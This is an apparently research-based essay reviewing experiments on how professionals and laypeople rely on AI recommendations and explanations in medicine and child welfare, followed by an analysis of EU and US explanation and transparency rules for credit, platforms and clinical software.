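
In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians judged two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

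Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the models moved that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so this gain could be due to chance, but a moderate benefit is also possible.

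The problem was visible in the heatmaps. For the model biased by age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and irrelevant to pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the model was using bone density, work out that this was a proxy for age, and conclude that the estimate was worthless. A line such as "If this patient were 60, the estimate would fall by half" would have removed some of these steps, but the trial didn't test one.

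Other studies of image explanations mostly agree. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and because everyone went through the conditions in that order, it might have come from seeing the scan a third time. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. At least one study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, does report a gain from explanations, which were modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning.

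One reason heatmaps and similar displays do so little may be that doctors don't turn to them when something is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in a simulated intensive care ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. Nineteen physicians prescribed fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation that was either safe or unsafe. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, so they seem to have noticed a problem, but they spent no more time on the explanations beside them. How long a physician looked at the explanations was also unrelated to how useful that physician said they were.

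### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Text from a language model is easier to read than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases and answered in free text.

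Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those given only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but this doesn't seem to fit the figures for agreement.

| Output | Model right | Agreed with right diagnosis | Agreed with wrong diagnosis |
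|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges include cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning agreed more often with the model's correct diagnoses, but they accepted its wrong diagnoses about as often as when it gave no explanation. Palod and colleagues found much the same pattern among non-experts who saw reasoning traces for exam problems.

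Part of the 7.2-point difference also comes from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on one more case in 20, which could account for several points. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning in a regression that controlled for whether the model was right. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, but that analysis used fewer cases, so it isn't decisive.

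Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses agreed with a wrong first entry most of the time. This is surprising, because doctors learn to consider alternatives so that they don't fix on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five options looks complete, so people stop thinking of a sixth. However, the model made more mistakes in this format, which was tested on a partly different set of cases. Some of those cases may have been hard enough that a radiologist would have made the same mistake alone, and nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the output.

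### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before showing them an AI assistant's. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer of CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages it relied on. They had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

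The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on what they thought of the passages.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
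| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When the passages seemed supportive, physicians switched often whether CORA was right or wrong. Their switching rates in those two cases differed by only 12 points, compared with 26 points when the passages seemed unconvincing. Persuasive passages therefore made physicians more willing to change their minds and apparently worse at judging when they should.

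Paying attention to the sources was still sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive passage, compared with 65.8% of those where they didn't. Going by the table, switching after a supportive passage gained 93 right answers and lost 15. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the 15 mistakes would affect patients.

The numbers for wrong advice are small, and the study can't show that the passages caused the switching. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already persuaded by the answer might have read them generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources. But the result does bear on whether sources help people who look at them, which the trivia experiment left open because most people never opened a link. These physicians had to look at every passage, with the relevant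 sentences highlighted, and a wrong answer could still look well supported. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

### Does expertise protect people from bad advice?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed the same four displays to 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians to compare professionals with the public. One display gave the model's prediction and confidence, and the others added either a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The laypeople had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points.

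| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

This pattern is familiar from laboratory studies, and it was strongest with the most readable explanation. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. It would therefore raise their overall accuracy with any model that is right more than about 58% of the time, but it would also make that model's mistakes harder to catch.

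Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article about the study, contrasts clinicians who caught the model's errors with a public that deferred to it.

The physicians' task makes this hard to accept as it stands. They had to identify a skin disease from a photograph, out of hundreds of possibilities, and without help they were right 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy was already so low that bad advice could not reduce it much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy figure.

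To address the difference in tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they got no case right when the model was wrong. But this label also fits a student who ignored the model and didn't know the answer, so it mixes deference with lack of skill. Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. In the 2025 paper, the prediction alone beat the written explanation by 8.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.268). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* states the overall finding more cautiously, saying that the effect of a fluent explanation weakens with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

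Wrong recommendations from a language model can worsen physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even when the physicians have been trained to evaluate a model's output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six vignettes after completing 20 hours of training on language models. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, and those doctors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. Every recommendation was presented in ChatGPT's own text, so the trial can't show whether a diagnosis without an explanation would have done less harm.

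Chanda and colleagues used the same two measures of reliance as Spillner and colleagues, so their physicians can be roughly compared with the laypeople who predicted whether students would drop out. When they were wrong and the model was right, the physicians switched to the model's answer 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the laypeople. When they were right and the model was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer 65% of the time, compared with 66% for the laypeople. The physicians therefore made better use of good advice but were no better at resisting bad advice. The tasks were very different, though, because a physician can recognise a correct diagnosis on seeing it, which nobody can do with a prediction that a student will drop out.

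Experts are also harder to persuade in general. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports on ear specialists of different ranks who read images with a model's advice. When the model contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted its advice 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. But professors who rejected the advice ended up with the right diagnosis in only 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents, so they were not right more often when they held out. The professors' disagreements with the model may have been harder to settle, since they had fewer of them to begin with.

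Professionals also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors received highly accurate advice on patients' risk of heart disease but still misjudged 29% of cases. The doctors' comments suggest they wanted an explanation when the advice differed from their own estimate. The researchers propose adding a list of risk factors, which would probably have made the doctors accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

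A warning about a particular recommendation may be more useful than an argument for it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with similar training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which was based on ratings by three other language models and gave no reasons. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. However, the three models could be expected to detect the planted errors because they had no part in making them. Models trained on similar data may share natural errors, and the light would then stay green.

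### Time pressure

None of the trials above randomly varied how much time professionals had, so they provide little evidence about the effects of time pressure in a busy clinic. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring, but the evidence for this link comes from only three studies.

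Explanations also take time to read. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with explanations laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout made no significant difference to accuracy, but there was little room for improvement. With three options per case, the doctors were right more than 95% of the time even when the system was less reliable. The layout did affect how long they took (flowcharts were slowest), how demanding they found the work and how much they trusted the system. They trusted it most with highlighted text, although Chu and colleagues had predicted they would trust it least. For a clinic choosing between layouts, the difference in time is perhaps more useful than the accuracy result.

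*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer to make them. The trial didn't test whether such a tool would help in a hospital that didn't allow doctors the extra time.

### Radiologists and child-welfare workers on the job

In a vignette experiment, researchers can give half the participants an explanation and hold everything else constant, so any difference between the groups comes from the display. But no patient suffers from a wrong answer, and the participants know only what is in the vignette. Professionals observed at work face real consequences and can draw on outside information, but the display is only one of many differences between their workplaces.

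Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). One department used an AI tool to detect breast cancer, another to detect lung cancer and the third to estimate children's bone age. None of the tools gave reasons for its results, which often differed from the radiologist's first reading. This made radiologists in all three departments less certain.

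Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly let the tool influence their final judgement. When it disagreed with them, they re-examined the scan to work out what it might have picked up, until they found a reason for its result or dismissed it. The researchers call this interrogating the tool. Radiologists in the other two departments saw the tool's results but did not interrogate them, and the results barely affected their diagnoses. A system can therefore be used daily, with a human formally reviewing each output, and still contribute almost nothing to the decision.

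None of the departments in the study had explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have spared professionals the work of questioning the model's results. It does show that when professionals disagree with the model and have the time and motivation, they look for evidence in the case itself. That fits Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from displays that help them verify a result. A marked spot on a scan that a radiologist can look at again may be more useful than an account of how the model weighed it.

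Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a harder test because workers saw a risk score but not the factors behind it. When somebody phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's long-term risk, based on county records. For the highest scores, investigation was the default and only a supervisor could approve an exception.

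De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used an accidental fault in this software, which for a time had miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. The researchers could compute the score each family should have had and compare it with the one displayed. The workers' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were clearly using it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

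So these workers could tell good advice from bad to some extent without an explanation, while the hospital clinicians with heatmaps were badly misled. The most likely reason is that the screeners had other sources of information. They had spoken to the caller and could look through the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that people improve on a model only when they have information it lacks, as the screeners did. A factor list could have helped them further. If the screen had shown "previous reports: 0" for a family with six, the screener might have found the cause of the error and reported it, and the county could have repaired the software.

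The researchers established only that workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and families with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. We also do not know how many of the overrides led to better outcomes for children.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed workers who used the same kind of score. The workers weighed it against what they knew about the family and what they believed the tool could and couldn't do. The screen didn't show the factors behind the score, so they formed those beliefs largely by watching how it changed from case to case. They also felt pressure from the organisation about how often they overrode it.

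The workers sometimes disagreed with the score without disputing the facts. They were judging whether a child was safe now, while the software predicted what would happen to the child over the following years, mainly whether the county would remove the child from home. Even an accurate list of factors would not have resolved these disagreements. The workers needed to know what the score predicted, which the screen could show in a single sentence.

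Overriding a score also carries a personal risk that vignettes don't reproduce. A screener who wrongly follows the score can blame the tool, but one who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone. That could push cautious workers towards agreement. However, clients may not accept the excuse. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) simulated a course adviser for 157 people. The adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser even when an AI system corrected the errors, and the correction did not increase trust in the AI system.

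### How often professionals open the panels

An explanation can't improve a decision if nobody opens it, and few figures from real workplaces show how often people do. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) comes closest to providing them. It reports which panels 31 counsellors opened in their everyday work with an assistant for answering clients in writing. They opened panels 1,128 times, most often the ones with suggested methods for handling the case (190 openings) and hypotheses about the client (178). They opened the annotations panel 36 times (3.2% of the total), or about once for each of the 36 conversations in the study.

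These counts don't separate explanations from other panel content, so they show only that professionals can be very selective about what they open. Counsellors who write to clients also have more time than call screeners with somebody on the line.

An organisation that already runs such a system could get better evidence than the vignette studies or workplace observations have provided. A bank could show the factor list to a randomly chosen half of its officers for six months and log which panels they open, which recommendations they override and why. Experienced colleagues could then review a sample of the files without knowing whether the officer had seen the list. The officers would be handling real applicants, and the display would be the only planned difference between the two groups.

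## What must the interface show by law?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that the person making a decision must see the reasons behind a model's recommendation. The narrower rules that exist either entitle the person affected by a decision to an explanation or set conditions for the software that professionals use. They also differ in whether they require an explanation of how the model produced its output or reasons to think the output is correct.

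| Rule | Who receives the information | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The person affected by an automated decision | On request | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations using high-risk systems, and the staff who oversee them | Before and during use | Start on 2 December 2027 for credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | On request | Start date has passed, but effect unclear |
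| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | At any time | In force |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The refused applicant | With the refusal, or on request afterwards | In force |
| US exemption for clinical software | The health professional | With the recommendation | In force, with new guidance |
| US certification rules for health records | Clinicians using the records | When they look for it | End on 28 December 2026 |

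### A €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the decision to refuse her.

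The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that CK could therefore demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the firm's account.

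The CJEU requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it may be enough to state how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to what the scoring system did. A reasonable argument from a secondary model, as in the proposal for Justifiable AI, would not meet this requirement unless it matched the system's actual process. If the real profile differed from the score CK received, the firm has to explain how it arrived at the real profile.

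CK still can't easily verify the explanation. She can obtain a copy of her data and correct mistakes in it, but the firm may claim that the rest is a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

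This duty requires the firm to explain how the output arose. The firm doesn't have to show that its factors predict unpaid phone bills, or that refusing someone at CK's level of risk is reasonable. The explanation is meant to help her contest the decision, but she has to look elsewhere for a standard to judge it against.

### When an officer signs the refusal

The GDPR right applies to decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so it may not cover a refusal by a loan officer who really weighs the file, though it may still cover one by an officer who merely follows the score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, in which a credit agency's score itself counted as an automated decision because a third party "draws strongly" on it. The bank in the loan example is in a slightly different position because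 it runs a vendor's model itself, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

The applicant's right may then depend on how heavily the officer relied on the screen. The applicant has no way of knowing this, and the bank may not know either unless it kept good records. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids much of this difficulty by letting consumers request a clear explanation whenever automated processing played a part in assessing their creditworthiness. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

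Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to decisions that a "deployer", here the bank, bases on a high-risk system's output. People significantly affected by such a decision in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights have the right to ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Because the article covers the decision as well as the output, a full answer would probably include the officer's reasons. "Main elements" might also include the lending policy that supports the refusal, which would give some justification for it, but the wording doesn't settle this.

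It is hard to say whether an applicant can use Article 86 now. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that Annex III includes credit assessment.

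Article 86 of the EU AI Act falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026 in *Article 113*, because it isn't among the postponed provisions. But the amendment did postpone the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that it doesn't owe explanations about high-risk systems until that section applies.

The exception for older systems may matter more than the dates. If a system is on the market before the new deadline, the Act will apply to its operators only after a significant change in its design. The amendment's preamble extends this to later copies of the same model. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged design for years, and its customers could apparently avoid Article 86 as well. Public authorities, however, must ensure that the high-risk systems intended for their use comply by 2 August 2030. Banks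 often retrain credit models, so whether they keep the exception will depend largely on which retraining counts as a significant change.

Involving an officer in the decision won't exempt the bank. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk based on the purpose for which the provider intends it, regardless of human involvement.

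### What the officer will have to see in Europe

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act come closest to regulating what the officer's screen shows. Under Article 13, the vendor must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations, any features that help explain an output and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

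That last item is required only "where applicable". The vendor must describe any explanation tools the system has, but the article doesn't clearly require a factor list for every recommendation. The general duty to make outputs interpretable could still require one if the officer couldn't make sense of "31%" without it.

Article 14 requires vendors to design systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

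The two articles combine both kinds of reason, but at different levels. The output must be interpretable in each case, while accuracy figures help show whether recommendations of this kind should be followed. Neither article requires the vendor to show that a particular applicant should be refused.

The article leaves open how a designer should keep an officer "aware" of automation bias. A permanent banner saying "Do not over-rely on this score" would be easy to add, but the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that knowing in general that a model can be wrong offers limited protection. A layout that makes disagreeing as easy as agreeing would do more to meet the article's aim.

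### The American refusal notice

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can list its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to request them.

The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed the bank's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score, so "default risk 31%" would not do. In the loan example, where the neighbourhood added most to the risk and missed payments came next, the core of a compliant notice could read:

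> We have declined your application for a loan. Our principal reasons were:
>
> 1. Neighbourhood of residence
> 2. Missed payments on other credit accounts

The notice would also need a standard statement that federal law forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race. If the bank learned of the missed payments from a credit report, it would have to name the company that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy.

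The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but must disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It gives "age of automobile" as an example. This is almost purely a duty of interpretability, because the lender must tell the applicant what counted without having to justify its use. If the factor was the applicant's neighbourhood, disclosing it could still be very useful, because it might lead the applicant or a lawyer to investigate whether the model is biased.

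A European explanation that followed the CJEU's suggestion might read:

> An automated system estimated your risk of default at 31%, using your address, repayment record, income and existing debts. It advises refusal above 25%. If your neighbourhood had been average, the estimate would have been 22%, and the system would have advised approval.

| What the applicant might ask | American notice | GDPR explanation |
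|---|---|---|
| Did my neighbourhood count? | Yes, if it was a principal reason | Yes |
| Would a different neighbourhood have changed the result? | Not required | Probably, if the bank explains by counterfactual |
| What data did you use about me? | Only what the reasons reveal | Yes |
| Do people from my street really repay less often? | No | No |
| Why is the cut-off 25%? | No | Probably not |

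The American duty also covers the reasons of human decision-makers. If an officer refuses an application after reviewing the file, the reasons in the notice must relate to what the officer actually considered. If an application neither clearly passes nor clearly fails the scoring stage and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. A bank that copies the model's top factors into every letter could therefore send an inaccurate notice, even if the list accurately reflects how the model produced its score.

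### Choosing the principal reasons

An applicant's principal reasons for denial depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary allows a comparison with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Both methods were designed for simple scorecards.

Suppose the people the bank's model only just approves have an average risk of 24% and tend to live in neighbourhoods rated as badly as this applicant's. The table shows how many points each factor adds to the risk.

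| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant | Just approved | Gap from average | Gap from just approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Other factors | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total risk | 31% | 10% | 24% | 21 | 7 |

The neighbourhood is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant. If the comparison is with people who were narrowly approved, the neighbourhood isn't a reason at all and the notice would list missed payments first, even though an average neighbourhood would have changed the advice.

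The two comparisons answer different questions, and neither is a mistake. The second shows the applicant how they differ from people who got a loan, which helps someone planning to apply again. But it could also keep the address out of the letter when an applicant would most want to know about it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has issued two circulars that address complex models. In 2022, it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is opaque, and that those who use post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on the agency's sample checklist. For example, a lender that refuses someone because of their profession probably can't give the reason as "insufficient projected income". The circulars are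 guidance that the agency can withdraw without changing the regulation, but the regulation itself requires lenders to give specific and principal reasons.

### Recommendations in a feed

The Digital Services Act applies a lighter version of the same idea to online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, it must let users switch between them directly from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear.

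The platform must explain which criteria matter most and why. Giving the reasons goes slightly beyond describing how the system works. For example, "We rank recent posts highly because users come here for news" gives a reason for the design, although not necessarily a good one. But every user gets the same explanation, and it doesn't tell them why a particular post appeared. The platform can also put the whole explanation in a document that few people read. A bank with a similar duty for its loan model could comply without changing the loan officer's screen.

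### Clinical software that a professional can check

In the United States, whether medical software counts as a medical device can depend on whether it explains its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The fourth is that the software is intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

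*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current interpretation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The guidance isn't binding, but it recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the output should include relevant details and flag missing or unexpected data. The recommendation also covers complex and proprietary software.

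One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. The doctor can see which clinical guideline the software applied, how the patient's details match its criteria, and whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another example is software that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, using their age and daily step count. It compares the patient with similar people and warns about days with no step count.

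These displays provide both kinds of reason. The match between the patient and the criteria shows how the software arrived at its list, and the guideline and its supporting studies are reasons to think the list is right. The doctor can check the match against the patient's record, the kind of verification that Fok and Weld think makes explanations useful. Credit law has no equivalent, partly because no authoritative guideline establishes who will repay a loan.

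The exemption does not cover much of the software tested in hospitals. Software that analyses a medical image remains a device however good its explanation is, so the pneumonia heatmaps and the melanoma displays could not have qualified. Software that advises patients directly, such as Docus, cannot qualify either, although the FDA may choose under other policies not to enforce its device rules.

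Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when action is urgent. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical. The move makes sense because professionals can't review an explanation they don't have time to read.

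The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, and doesn't require evidence that doctors carry out the review or do it well. CORA's sources sometimes misled even physicians who had to assess every passage.

### Health records

For nearly two years, a US rule known as HTI-1 has required developers who include predictive tools in certified health-record systems to give users "source attributes" for those tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers can put this information on the screen, behind a click, or on a linked page.

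According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule's transparency requirements are meant to help users judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The required information describes the tool as a whole. A clinician could learn that its developers trained it only on adults, which would be a good reason to ignore its advice about a child, but not why it rated a particular patient as high-risk.

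These requirements will end on 28 December 2026, when a new rule from ONC, the office that certifies the software, takes effect. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule, published on 28 October, removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals that want the information will now have to negotiate for it. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*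 advises developers to check whether they still have duties under their contracts, FDA rules and civil-rights law.

The agency's reason is plausible for a clinician during a consultation, who is unlikely to follow a link about training data. But the linked page could help a hospital choose between two tools, or decide not to use one for children. That would be a benefit even if no clinician opened the page, and a study of bedside decisions would not measure it.

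### Complying with a display that nobody can use

An organisation can disclose everything a rule requires without helping the reader understand it. For example, a bank could send a refused applicant its scoring formula or a very long list of factors. A vendor could put a model's known weaknesses on page 90 of the instructions.

The CJEU gives the clearest answer on information overload. It ruled that neither a bare formula nor a description of every step is enough, and so treated intelligibility as part of the duty to explain. A company can't avoid that duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. The American approach to refusal notices is simpler, as the commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

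A short explanation makes it easier to leave out something important. In the loan example, removing the missed payments would lower the risk from 31% to 24%, if the factors simply add up, and change the advice to "approve". The bank could truthfully tell the applicant this without mentioning that an average neighbourhood would have had the same effect. Martens and colleagues' lender hid the role of the applicant's sex in the same way. The CJEU's ruling offers some protection by requiring the bank to make clear which data it used, but an address in a list of inputs is easy to overlook. An authority that suspected an omission could demand the model's details and test other changes itself.

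The FDA advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate, which amounts to progressive disclosure. It also says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design lets professionals review the basis for a recommendation. This is the only one of these answers that involves watching people use the display. But a usability test could show that doctors found and understood the guideline behind a recommendation without showing that they would reject the recommendation if it were wrong. To find that out, the developer would have to include some wrong recommendations in the test, and the FDA doesn't ask for this in its guidance.

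## Do explanation displays make anyone more accountable?

A bank can follow every disclosure rule and never have to defend refusing a loan. Bovens considers someone accountable only if a particular forum can question them, judge what they did and bring about consequences. The loan example involves three such relationships, and an explanation display contributes differently to each.

| Who answers to whom | What the display adds to the account | What it adds to the questioning | What it adds to the consequences |
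|---|---|---|---|
| The officer, to a supervisor or court | What the officer could have known | "You saw that the address decided this. What did you do about it?" | It can remove an excuse or supply one |
| The bank, to the applicant | The main factors, if the refusal letter repeats them | Specific facts and factors to dispute | None, unless a reviewer, regulator or court acts |
| The vendor, to the bank | Evidence of how the model treats many applicants | "Why does the neighbourhood count for so much?" | None beyond what the contract and the law provide |

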